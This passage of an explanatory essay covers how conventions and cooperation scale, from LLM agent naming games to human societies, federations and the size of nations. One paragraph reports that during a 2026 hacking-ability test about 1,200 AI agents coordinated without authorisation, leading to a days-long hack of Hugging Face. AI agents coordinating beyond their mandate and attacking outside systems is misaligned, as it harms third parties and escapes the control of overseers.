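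Programs that are not language models can also agree on this scale. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports on populations of small neural networks trained to name things to one another. Communication succeeded 99 per cent of the time among 10 agents, 97 per cent among 100 and 96 per cent among 1,000. But each agent needed about 100,000 interactions, so the largest population required 50 million in total.

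These results fit the idea that the limit De Marzo and colleagues found depends on how agents learn about one another and does not apply to agreement in general. They do not prove it, because the naming games also gave agents a memory and a reward for matching.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, although Ashery and colleagues had expected each letter to win equally often. This was partly because agents favoured some letters from the start. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, most agents chose "A" in their first game, and populations always settled on it. But a population could also come to favour a letter that its members did not favour at the start.

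The researchers traced how this happened in a game with two names, Q and M. In the first round, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose each name about half the time. They almost always kept their name after a match and switched after a mismatch, so the two names were still level in the second round. A difference appeared in the third round, among agents who had failed twice. Those who had played M and then Q chose M 85 per cent of the time, but those who had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all likely histories, the chance of an agent choosing M was now 56 per cent. More agents then met M, succeeded with it and kept it, and M became the usual convention.

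This kind of bias is more decisive in larger populations. In Flint and colleagues' simulations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 per cent of the time in the smallest population they show, and every time in the largest. Chance can decide which word a small group settles on, but random choices average out as the group grows, so a slight but consistent bias determines the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

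A population can reverse its members' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay", so someone who tested only individual agents would have predicted the wrong convention.

All the agents in these populations ran on the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play naming games together, they tend to adopt the more capable model's choice of name, a result it finds across seven families of models. The suggested reason is that every agent repeats the name it has seen most often, but larger models do so more consistently. A population with no appointed leader may therefore still follow one kind of agent more than the others.

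### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population has agreed on a convention, an agent that tries something new fails to match its partner, so the convention tends to last. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly it holds by adding committed agents that always used the name the population had not chosen. Everyone else switched only when the committed agents exceeded a certain share of the population. With fewer, the population stayed mixed.

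In experiments with people that used a similar game, about 25 per cent of the group had to be committed to replace an established name. Among language models, the share ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48 running on Llama 3) to 67 per cent (16 of 24 agents running on Llama 2). It depended on the model and on the name already in use, because a name that a population was likely to adopt was also harder to remove. With Llama 3.1, a population that had unanimously adopted the less likely name abandoned it without any committed agents.

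Later work has not found a single threshold either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that six committed agents out of 24, the same 25 per cent share as in humans, overturned a convention within 162 games, but this was one run of one model. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the required share also varies with population size before levelling off in large populations. Unanimity is therefore a poor guide to stability, because two populations may both follow a convention without exception when one dissenter could change it in the first and the second would need sixteen.

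### Norms among agents in 2026

In these experiments, researchers decided what the agents could agree about. But during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed conventions that nobody had asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this unauthorised coordination led to a hack of the company Hugging Face that lasted several days.

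*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the conventions that agents developed with those that people improvise in disasters. The agents developed standard ways to identify themselves, mark types of message and reply. They also managed shared resources with labels such as "owner", "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". These conventions spread by imitation, and agents sometimes came up with the same one independently. Simon had seen a similar process on Twitter during the 2013 siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, when people used several competing hashtags and settled on one after the emergency responders coordinated.

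Labels of this kind go further than a choice between Q and M, because an agent that leaves alone a resource another agent has marked as its own may have given something up. But Simon cautions that it is unclear how many agents complied, how long the conventions lasted, or what happened to agents who ignored them. Without that information, we can't tell whether "VETO" was a norm that influenced what agents did or just a word that many of them used.

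### From a shared label to a costly rule

A skipper loses nothing by keeping to the right bank when everyone else does, but each of the ten towns gives something up by keeping to the catch limit, and so is tempted to exceed it. Neither De Marzo and colleagues nor Ashery and colleagues gave their agents such a temptation.

Adding one to the majority-force model shows what might change. Let m now measure how many towns keep to the limit, from −1 if none do to 1 if all do, and subtract a temptation h from the pull of the majority:

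P(m) = ½[tanh(βm − h) + 1].

Suppose there are many towns, β is 2 and h is 0.5. If all the towns start by keeping to the limit, compliance settles at about 90 per cent. If h is 0.6 instead, compliance falls below 1 per cent. A small rise in the price of fish could therefore lead most towns to abandon a rule that had looked secure.

Establishing the rule is also harder than keeping it. With h at 0.5, the pull of the majority can sustain the limit only if about four in five towns already keep to it. If only half do, compliance collapses. Towns that copy one another could preserve a costly rule they already had, but to create one they would need some other push, such as a fine or an agreement to start on the same day. More towns would make the problem worse, because the temptation to exceed the limit grows with their number.

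Some experimental evidence suggests that agreement is harder when agents want different things. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents chose between red and blue in games where preferences were evenly split, and the researchers measured the largest connected group that formed. Most openly available models formed smaller groups when neighbours could talk than when nobody could. With communication, most did no better than agents who moved at random, and some did worse. The task was only a choice of colour, but the results suggest that talking is not enough to overcome even a mild conflict of interest.

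Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no group of AI agents yet amounts to a full society. They propose four criteria:

- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent pursues its own interests or those of its user, even when they conflict with what others want. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer who exist only to produce the same piece of software do not qualify.
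- **Rules and governance.** The agents share rules about what they may do, how to settle conflicts and what follows from a violation. Agents who merely run into one another on the open internet lack these.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make their own decisions. Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies belong to a society of trading firms, and do not form one of their own.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact over a long period, so that patterns emerge which nobody could explain by looking at the members one by one. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few.

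Lee and colleagues credit Ashery and colleagues with showing that agents can form conventions through decentralised interaction, but find the experiment weak on individual objectives, scale and complexity, since the agents were nearly identical and had only two conventions to choose from. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more scale and complexity, with a large population posting, commenting and voting. But outsiders can't tell how far the agents act on their own decisions or on their users' instructions, or whether they have stable goals of their own.

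Lee and colleagues define the criterion of rules and governance in terms of constraints that the system or platform places on its agents, so the definition includes some kind of authority. But the clearest evidence that norms can spread without an authority would be a large group of agents with conflicting goals who made themselves a rule that required sacrifices and penalised those who broke it, without a platform doing it for them. None of these experiments has produced such a group, and in most of them the agents had nothing to lose by agreeing.

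## What has made human societies grow larger?

Animals and insect colonies formed when units that had lived alone joined together. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events the major transitions in evolution. Their list runs from the joining of genes into chromosomes to the change from primate groups to human societies. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a transition as a change after which units that could replicate independently no longer can. A liver cell, for example, can divide inside a body, but it can't live in a pond as its distant ancestors did.

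Competition among the parts of a larger unit can destroy it. A cancer cell, for example, leaves more descendants than its neighbours until it kills the body they all depend on. A larger unit therefore lasts only if something limits this competition.

### What holds cells and colonies together

One answer is relatedness. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* states Hamilton's rule as follows. Natural selection favours helping if rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is how much the help increases the recipient's reproduction, and c is how much it reduces the helper's. A termite is as closely related to its full siblings as to its own offspring (r = 0.5), so it passes on more of its genes as a worker if it can raise even slightly more siblings in a colony than offspring alone. Half-siblings have an r of only 0.25, so it would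 have to raise twice as many of them. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where the founding female had mated with one male and never mated with another.

Policing can also curb selfish behaviour in groups where relatedness is low. In some wasps, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, so a worker gains little by laying her own. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that their policing is most intense in the groups with the lowest relatedness.

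Division of labour makes the parts depend on one another. In the green alga *Volvox*, about 2,000 small cells swim and a few large ones reproduce. The swimmers leave no descendants except through the large cells, which would sink without the swimmers.

Parts may also share a fate, even if they are unrelated. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that were unrelated to the cell that took them in. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* calls a union between unrelated partners "egalitarian" and a union between relatives "fraternal". A mitochondrion dies if its cell dies, but the partners' interests can still diverge, because mitochondria usually pass only from mother to offspring. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which does not carry those genes.

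### How far human societies resemble organisms

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues that people increasingly function as parts of a larger unit. He used archaeological and historical accounts of the last 12,000 years to judge societies by size, specialisation and how inseparable their members were. The largest polity, or independent political unit, grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Members became nearly inseparable in the city-states of Mesopotamia, where a potter might never have learned to grow food. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, find that human cooperation shares division of labour, communication and dependence on others with multicellular organisms.

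These criteria leave out reproduction, which defines a transition in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*. Unlike liver cells, people still have children of their own, and a family can emigrate and raise them in another country. States split or absorb one another, but they don't regularly produce offspring that resemble them. Human societies have therefore come closer to a biological transition in how people make a living than in how they reproduce. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* discusses whether the adoption of grain farming should count as a transition in its own right, since it reorganised human work much as growing fungi reorganised the work of some ants and termites.

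### The arithmetic of selection between groups

Competition between groups can spread a habit that puts each person who follows it at a disadvantage. Suppose two river towns have 100 fishermen each, and a fisherman normally catches 100 kilograms a week. Wide-mesh nets let young fish escape, which reduces the user's catch by 1 kilogram, but those fish grow up in the town's own stretch of river. If everyone in a town used these nets, each fisherman there would catch 30 kilograms more. If only some do, each fisherman's gain is proportionally smaller. Sixty fishermen use them in the upper town and 40 in the lower town.

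| | Catch with wide mesh | Catch with narrow mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Upper town | 117 kg | 118 kg |
| Lower town | 111 kg | 112 kg |
| Average over both towns | 114.6 kg | 114.4 kg |

Users of wide mesh catch less than their neighbours in both towns, but they catch more on average because more of them live in the successful town. If apprentices from anywhere on the river choose masters in proportion to their catch, and then use the same nets as their masters, wide mesh will spread. If the benefit were 20 kilograms instead of 30, users of wide mesh would average 109.4 kilograms and the others 109.6, and wide mesh would decline.

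The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the general condition. It splits the change in a trait into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. Let V_B be the variance in the trait between groups and V_W the average variance within them. Each extra user raises a group's average success in proportion to b − c, but has less success than the non-users in the group, by c. The trait's direction of change therefore has the same sign as

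(b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − c(V_B + V_W).

This is positive if V_B/(V_B + V_W) > c/b, so the trait spreads if the share of variation that lies between groups exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. That share is 4 per cent for the two towns, so the benefit must exceed 25 times the cost. At 5 per cent, the benefit must exceed 20 times the cost.

Geneticists call this share F_ST. Handley and Mathew (2020) point out in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* that F_ST approximately equals r in large groups, so the condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. Selection can therefore favour the same sacrifices among strangers as within a family, if the strangers are alike enough in the relevant trait and different enough from outsiders.

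### Why culture meets the condition more easily

Migration reduces genetic differences between groups faster than cultural ones, because a woman who marries into the next town brings her genes with her but can adopt the town's customs. In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared the two kinds of difference between neighbouring populations, taking their cultural data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. The share of variation that lay between groups was about ten times larger for culture than for genes, so they concluded that selection between large groups is more plausible for cultural traits.

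Handley and Mathew looked for the effects of such selection among herders in northern Kenya, whose communities raid one another for livestock and compete for pasture. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups about 49 social norms. Differences between any two of the groups accounted for 8.7 to 21.5 per cent of the variation in norms. For selection to favour a norm that disadvantages those who follow it, the benefit would therefore have to be more than about 5 to 11 times the disadvantage. In a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, differences between groups accounted for at most 0.2 per cent of genetic variation, which would require a benefit 500 times the disadvantage.

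The herders also judged stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger. Fewer people endorsed cooperation when the two characters' groups differed more in their norms. When the cultural share rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the predicted probability of endorsing cooperation nearly halved. Differences in norms about raiding had the largest effect, which fits the idea that these norms evolved through competition between groups.

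But cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best even though they were the least correlated with distance. Cooperation could also lead groups to share norms, because groups that cooperate meet more often. The Rendille, a small group, were more willing to cooperate with the powerful Samburu than with another Rendille clan, probably because they needed the Samburu's friendship.

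Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, raise the more general problem that there may be no distinct groups for selection to act on. Customs may change gradually across a landscape, as accents often do, so that two distant towns differ a great deal even though no boundary separates one group from another. The benefit required also depends on which groups are compared. In surveys that compare ethnic groups within countries, only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in cultural norms lies between groups, so the benefit would have to exceed 50 to 100 times the cost.

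The condition also assumes that the costs and benefits of a trait don't depend on how many others follow it. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) shows that when they do, differences between groups can have the opposite effect. Suppose most towns close the river in May, which is better for the fish, but a few close it in April. If the April towns keep to themselves, they match one another and have no reason to switch. If they mixed with the rest, they would keep failing to match and would soon switch to May. Bell also co-wrote the 2009 comparison, so the paper is a refinement from within the field.

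### Do people follow costly norms at all?

Researchers call this process cultural group selection, but they disagree about how it works. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), Smith separates several versions. In early ones, people conform to the majority even when it leaves them worse off, so cooperative groups stay cooperative and then outcompete others. Smith finds little evidence for this kind of conformity. In experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which makes them less cooperative in games where cheaters earn more.

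More recent versions of the theory rely on punishment. If the upper town fines anyone who uses narrow mesh, wide mesh becomes the cheaper choice and c is no longer a cost. Selfish people will then follow the rule, so the calculation about sacrifice no longer matters. Competition instead decides which of many self-enforcing rules survives. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, who helped develop the theory, now describes it this way.

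Smith accepts that larger and better organised groups have displaced smaller ones throughout history, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as uncritically as the punishment version implies. People often design rules to suit themselves, and sometimes ignore the norms they profess. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* (Kline, Waring and Salerno, 2017) adds that showing a rule benefits a group does not show that group selection produced it. A town council might have adopted wide mesh because someone argued well for it, without any competition from another town.

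### Why larger groups need levels

A group that wins land and people also has to manage them. More members mean many more pairs who might quarrel, and in 1982 the archaeologist Gregory Johnson named the resulting strain "scalar stress". He drew on laboratory studies of small groups, on how many subordinates managers supervise, and on the !Kung San, foragers in southern Africa. Groups of equals tended to run into trouble above about six members. Such a group could split up, appoint a leader, or combine its members into larger units that each acted as one member. Large !Kung camps combined in this way, with extended families replacing separate households as the units that had to agree.

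The river towns could do the same. If the ten towns form two districts of five, and each district sends one delegate to meet the other's, there are 10 pairs in each district and one pair of delegates, or 21 pairs instead of 45. The reduction is greater with more towns. A thousand towns could form 100 district councils of ten, which send delegates to ten regional councils, which send delegates to one river council. Each of these 111 councils contains 45 pairs, so there are 4,995 pairs instead of 499,500. Ten times as many towns would need only one more level. A council of ten is larger than Johnson's figure of six, but the principle is the same.

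Anthropologists often measure political complexity by the number of such levels above the local community. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* notes that the main database for this, the *Ethnographic Atlas*, now covers 1,264 societies. An older scheme sorted societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, but critics objected that four categories were too few to capture the variety among societies.

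Each added level makes news less reliable, because more people have to pass it on. If one report in ten goes wrong at each step up, only 73 per cent are still intact after the three steps to the river council. Written records would reduce these errors.

### Ten thousand years of data

Researchers built the Seshat databank to test such ideas on past societies. *Rise of the war machines* explains that they chose regions of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres around the world and recorded the polities that occupied each one over time. A polity can be anything from an independent village to an empire.

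In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) studied 285 polities in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money, and applied principal component analysis to 414 observations. This method finds the weighted score that captures as much of the variation as possible. A single score captured 77 per cent of the variation, which means that a society with a large population usually also had more officials, more writing and more developed money. Polities nearly always moved up this scale with time.

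Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data. They observe that anyone would expect the nine characteristics to rise together, and that a single score can hide the order in which they rise. So they added the next most important score, which captures only 6 per cent of the variation. It measures how advanced a polity's writing and money are relative to its size.

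As overall complexity increases, this second score falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues infer that societies first grow mainly in size until they reach a "scale threshold", where further growth seems to depend on better ways to handle information. Upper Egypt had reached this threshold by about 3600 BC. Once a society passes an "information threshold", it again grows mainly in size. The Kansai region of Japan was just below this second threshold in AD 400 and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a script and tax policies modelled on China's, and a formal law code. Its dominant clan had also greatly extended its territory.

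The pattern was much weaker in the Americas. Of the six American regions in the sample, only Cuzco under the Inca crossed both thresholds. Cahokia, a town on the Mississippi, came close to the scale threshold around AD 1200 but did not cross it. Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies stayed small because they lacked animals that could carry riders or heavy loads, and so never faced much pressure to develop writing. But the sample leaves out the Maya, who had writing, as well as Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

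Shin and colleagues drew their main conclusions by looking at graphs, and the thresholds are averages with many exceptions. They also found that societies fall into two clusters, one simple and one complex, but concluded that this was probably an artefact of how developed each region already was when its records began. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found two similar clusters among 271 societies, with five smaller clusters inside them, but interpret the two main clusters as real types.

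*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies also lose size and complexity, though less often than they gain them, and that some of these losses occur because a society failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area. Shin and colleagues suggest that such failures may explain some collapses with no obvious outside cause, but they had too few cases to test the idea.

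### Disputes over the databank

Much of this evidence comes from one databank, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, counts eight studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. A mistake in the databank could therefore affect most of these studies.

The most serious dispute concerned religion. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim and other critics found that the analysis had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that nobody believed in them, and that the result depended on this choice. Historians also questioned how research assistants had coded the sources. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, then published a revised analysis that reached the same conclusion.

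In their 2018 study of complexity, Turchin and colleagues filled each gap in the data with several plausible values and repeated the analysis, so that the results reflected uncertainty about the past. This is much safer than counting unknowns as zeros. It still assumes that the known cases are a fair guide to the unknown ones, and small societies without writing leave the least evidence.

### Conquest, and nowhere to flee

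None of this explains why people accepted rule by a larger society. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that villages rarely give up their independence willingly, and that states therefore began in conquest. Because villages also fought in many places where no state formed, he proposed that conquest produced states only where the losers could not leave, a condition he called circumscription.

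Conquerors can build larger societies where the people they defeat have nowhere good to go. Suppose a fisherman catches 100 kilograms a week at home and could catch 80 on an empty river nearby. He will leave if a conqueror demands more than 20 kilograms a week in tribute. If there is only desert beyond the valley, where he could find 10 kilograms of food a week, he will stay even if the conqueror demands almost 90. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on either side, defeated villages had to submit and pay tribute, and the winners grew from chiefdoms into states. In the Amazon basin, defeated villagers could move deeper into the forest.

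States also arose in places without such barriers. Carneiro answered that dense neighbours can trap people as effectively as a desert, and that people may stay near unusually rich land or fishing grounds even when they could leave. These additions make the theory fit more cases but also make it harder to disprove. Conquerors must also keep control of what they take, and a ruler who cannot record which villages have paid will struggle to hold many of them. This may be why growth in the Seshat data slows until information systems improve.

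Turchin and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible causes of social complexity, including agriculture, warfare, class conflict and the need for public goods such as irrigation. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of these causes to see which best predicted later changes in complexity. The best model combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Because the causes had to come before the changes, this is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but some unmeasured factor could still have caused both.

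Military technology is only an indirect measure of conquest. Cavalry lets one town subdue its neighbours, but it also gives them a reason to unite by treaty before an attack. Both produce a larger society, so a databank's records of size and weapons are not enough to tell whether a society grew by conquest or by treaty.

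## Why would separate units accept a common government?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that leaders who give up powers to join a federation do so as part of a bargain. The leaders who offer the bargain want to control more territory, either to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own, but they cannot or do not want to take it by force. The leaders who accept want protection from the threat or a share of what the union might win.

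Suppose a port at the river mouth has 50 armed boats and begins to raid the ten towns. The largest town has 30 boats and the others have three each, so any town fighting alone would lose to the port, but together they have 57. If the largest town tried to conquer its neighbours, it would lose boats it needs against the port, so it proposes a common fleet under a river council and lets each town keep control of its own schools and markets. If the port later scraps its fleet, the largest town and the smaller ones all have less reason to keep the bargain.

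Riker thought that a federation could form only if a leader wanted to expand and a threat or opportunity moved the others to accept. A federation that formed without any threat or opportunity would therefore contradict his theory. A threat that led to no federation would not, because he did not claim that these conditions always produce one.

### The American bargain

The American union of 1787–89 fits the theory well. Nationalists such as James Madison and Alexander Hamilton wanted a much stronger central government but had no army that could impose one on thirteen states. Britain still held forts on American soil near the Great Lakes, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. Congress could do little about either, because it could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. John Jay wrote five of the *Federalist Papers*, a series of essays defending the new constitution,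 and four of his five concern foreign dangers.

Foreign danger explains the timing less well, because the states had faced a greater danger during their war with Britain and yet agreed then only to a loose league. Some of the changes by 1787 were economic. States taxed one another's goods, Congress could not repay its war debts, and indebted farmers in Massachusetts had taken up arms against the courts. Rhode Island, the last of the thirteen states to join, refused until May 1790 and then joined under pressure from the union itself, just after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

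### A federation without an enemy

In January 1958 ten British territories in the Caribbean formed the West Indies Federation, largely at Britain's urging. Neither of Riker's conditions seems to have been present. Britain handled defence, no neighbour threatened the islands, and no island's leaders were trying to extend their control over the rest.

The government of the West Indies Federation could not levy an income tax for its first five years and depended on contributions from the member territories. Jamaica had more than half the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the lower house, and it lay about 1,800 kilometres from the federal capital in Trinidad. Many Jamaicans expected to have to subsidise the poorer islands and feared that federal taxes would hurt their new industries. In a referendum in September 1961, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad and Tobago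 followed, and the federation dissolved in May 1962.

Riker would have expected the collapse, but the lack of an enemy may not have caused it. The members also gained little from the union, shared its burdens unevenly and lived far apart. Any of these could have broken up the union even with a hostile navy nearby.

### The critics' cases

The British political scientist Anthony Birch objected that Nigeria's regions had federated in the 1950s without a foreign enemy, and suggested that their leaders were more worried about trouble at home. In 1975 Riker restated his condition to include internal threats. The new version covers Nigeria, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because nearly every country faces some internal threat.

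Belgium fits Riker's account less easily, because no separate governments met to form a larger state. It had been a unitary state since the nineteenth century and became a federation in stages between 1970 and 1993 to settle disputes between Dutch and French speakers. The political scientist Alfred Stepan called this "holding together", as opposed to the "coming together" of the American states, and argued that Riker had generalised too much from the American case.

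A threat also does not explain why states would federate rather than form an alliance. The river towns could pool their boats by treaty and give up much less. But each town could then keep its boats at home and hope the others would fight, whereas a common government could tax every town and build the boats itself. Federation should therefore appeal most to leaders who need help and do not trust their neighbours' promises.

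An outside threat does not always keep a federation together. Singapore joined the new federation of Malaysia in 1963, when Indonesia was sending armed raiders into the federation's territory. Singapore and Malaysia separated in 1965, while the conflict was still going on.

### Sharing costs and living with disagreement

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on an outside enemy. Many of a government's costs are fixed. A small country needs a supreme court, a currency and embassies just as a large one does, so each taxpayer pays less when there are more taxpayers. But larger countries also contain more disagreement, and all their citizens have to live under the same laws. Spolaore's *The Economics of Political Borders* (2012) contrasts this with choosing sandwiches. People who prefer turkey and people who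 prefer chicken can each buy their own, but citizens of the same country cannot each have their own foreign policy.

In the model, everyone in the world lives along a line of length one, at even intervals, and people who live close together want similar policies. The total population counts as one. Each nation is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle, because that is where a majority of its citizens would put it. The model has four symbols:

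- N is the number of nations, all of equal size.
- g is the benefit that a person gets from a government located exactly where they live.
- a is the fraction of that benefit that a person loses for each unit of distance from the government.
- k is the fixed cost of running one government.

Each nation has a length of 1/N, so its citizens live between 0 and 1/(2N) from the government, and 1/(4N) away on average. The average loss from disagreement is therefore ga/(4N). Running N governments costs kN, so the total cost is

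ga/(4N) + kN.

An extra nation reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when these two effects balance, which happens when ga/(4N²) = k. The efficient number of nations is therefore

N = √(ga/4k).

If ga is 16 and k is 0.01, N is √400, or 20.

| Number of nations | Cost of disagreement | Cost of government | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
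| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If k quadruples to 0.04, the efficient number falls to 10. It only halves because N depends on the square root of k.

Differences between peoples seem to affect where countries break up, although distance along a line is a crude measure of disagreement. Spolaore cites a study of Europe in which genetic, linguistic and cultural distances helped explain the timing and pattern of secessions from Yugoslavia.

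The model leaves out a benefit of diversity that Madison described in 1787. Opponents of the American constitution said that a republic with such a large territory and varied population was absurd. Madison replied that a majority would find it harder to impose its will in a larger and more varied community. If the river union also took in farming, mining and weaving towns, for example, the seven towns that sell fish might no longer have a majority.

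### Why voters choose too many nations

Suppose ga is 16, k is 3 and everyone lives in one nation. The average loss from disagreement is 4 and each person pays 3 in tax, for a total of 7. If the nation split in two, the average loss would fall to 2 but the tax would rise to 6. The total would be 8, so people would be worse off on average.

A majority would still vote for it. Half the population lives in the two outer quarters of the line. Each of them would be a quarter of a unit closer to a capital, which is worth 4 to them, and would pay 3 more in tax. People just inside those quarters would also gain a little, so supporters would outnumber opponents. The half of the population nearest the old capital would lose an average of 3 each, but each person has one vote regardless of how much they gain or lose.

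The same reasoning applies when there are many nations. Voters settle on about √(ga/2k) nations, 41 per cent more than the efficient number. With ga at 16 and k at 0.01, they choose 28 instead of 20, which raises the total cost only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42.

In principle, people near the capital could pay people near the borders to stay. Such payments are rare, Spolaore explains, because it is hard to measure how much a region dislikes its government, and because a government can break a promise of lower taxes once the region has given up its chance to leave. An outside guarantee helps. For example, a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria allowed disputes over the German-speaking province of Bolzano to go to the International Court of Justice.

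Countries more often transfer money from rich regions to poor ones, but this can make a union less stable, because the regions that object most to the government are not always the poor ones. Voters in a rich region may also decide to leave the union to stop paying, as many Jamaicans did.

Dictators, by contrast, tend to build countries that are too large, because a ruler who lives off taxes and can ignore his subjects' wishes gains from every extra taxpayer. The model therefore predicts that democracy will lead to secessions.

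The conclusion that voters choose too many nations depends on the model's assumptions. In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) let citizens choose how much their government spends. He usually found too many nations as well, but nations could be too large when public services were a poor substitute for things people could buy for themselves. According to a review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, small nations have to compete for citizens and capital, which pushes their governments to improve. The model cannot include this benefit because it assumes that every government already gives the median voter what he wants. If the benefit is large, 28 nations might be better than 20.

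### How war and trade change the number

The model can also include Riker's threat. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, suppose that people from different countries sometimes meet and have to divide something valuable. With probability p they come into conflict, and the country that spends more on defence gets the larger share. If e is each person's equal share of what they are dividing, the number of nations becomes

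N = √((ga − pe)/2k).

Without conflict, this gives the same 28 nations as before, but if pe is 8, it gives 20. Conflict favours larger countries because their citizens meet fewer foreigners and split defence costs among more people. A leader who thinks war has become more likely therefore has a reason to accept a union he would once have refused.

The model also predicts that countries will break up when the danger of war recedes. More than twenty new states have appeared since 1990, most of them from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. This fits the prediction, but those countries also became more democratic in the same years, and the model predicts that democratization leads to secessions too. The Soviet break-up was also part of how the Cold War ended, so it can hardly have been only a result of the reduced danger of war.

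Open trade also reduces the benefits of size. Suppose a boatyard needs 10,000 customers to build boats cheaply. If borders are closed to trade, only a country with at least that many customers can have cheap boats. If borders are open, a country of 500 people can build boats for the whole river, or buy them from someone who does. It can have laws that suit its own citizens and still have cheap boats.

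*Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) counts 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002, a period in which trade also became much freer. Singapore, with about 3 million people, had the fastest growth in income per person of any country between 1960 and 1990. Spolaore reports more systematic evidence that a large population helps a country's economy more when the country is relatively closed to trade. Small countries also lose more from trade barriers, so they have more reason to oppose them. The world could settle into either of two stable patterns, with a few large, closed countries or many small, open ones.

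But the relationship between trade and the number of countries has not always run in this direction. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, note that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the first great expansion of world trade. Perhaps the direction changed because governments found a different way to remove trade barriers. In the nineteenth century they often annexed or merged with the country across the border. Since 1950 they have had a better alternative in the trade treaty, which opens the border and leaves both governments in place.

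### Two theories of European integration

The European Union began with treaties of this kind, but its members now share a court, a parliament and, in most cases, a currency. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) compares the main explanations for this integration.

Ernst Haas developed neofunctionalism in the 1950s. According to this theory, governments that work together in one field create problems they can solve only by working together in others, a process called spillover. For example, if the river towns agree to close the river in the same month, they soon need common wardens, and then a common court to hear appeals against the wardens' fines. Firms, unions and officials who find the common institutions useful press for more of them, and the officials who run those institutions help broker the next agreement. Nobody has to plan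 the result. Each step looks like a small fix to a practical problem, but going back becomes hard because so many people have adapted to the arrangements.

In Andrew Moravcsik's theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, national governments stay in charge. Domestic groups, mainly businesses, first shape what each government wants. The governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Finally, the governments give common institutions just enough power to make sure everyone keeps the agreement. The towns would have a common court on this theory too, but only because all ten governments had decided they were better off with one.

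Each theory has to explain the euro crisis, which followed the financial crash of 2008. Countries that had adopted the euro could no longer make their exports cheaper by letting their own currencies fall. They had no common fund to help a member in a slump, and a treaty stopped the EU from acting as insurer of last resort. By 2010 Greece was close to bankruptcy, and a Greek default could have broken up the eurozone.

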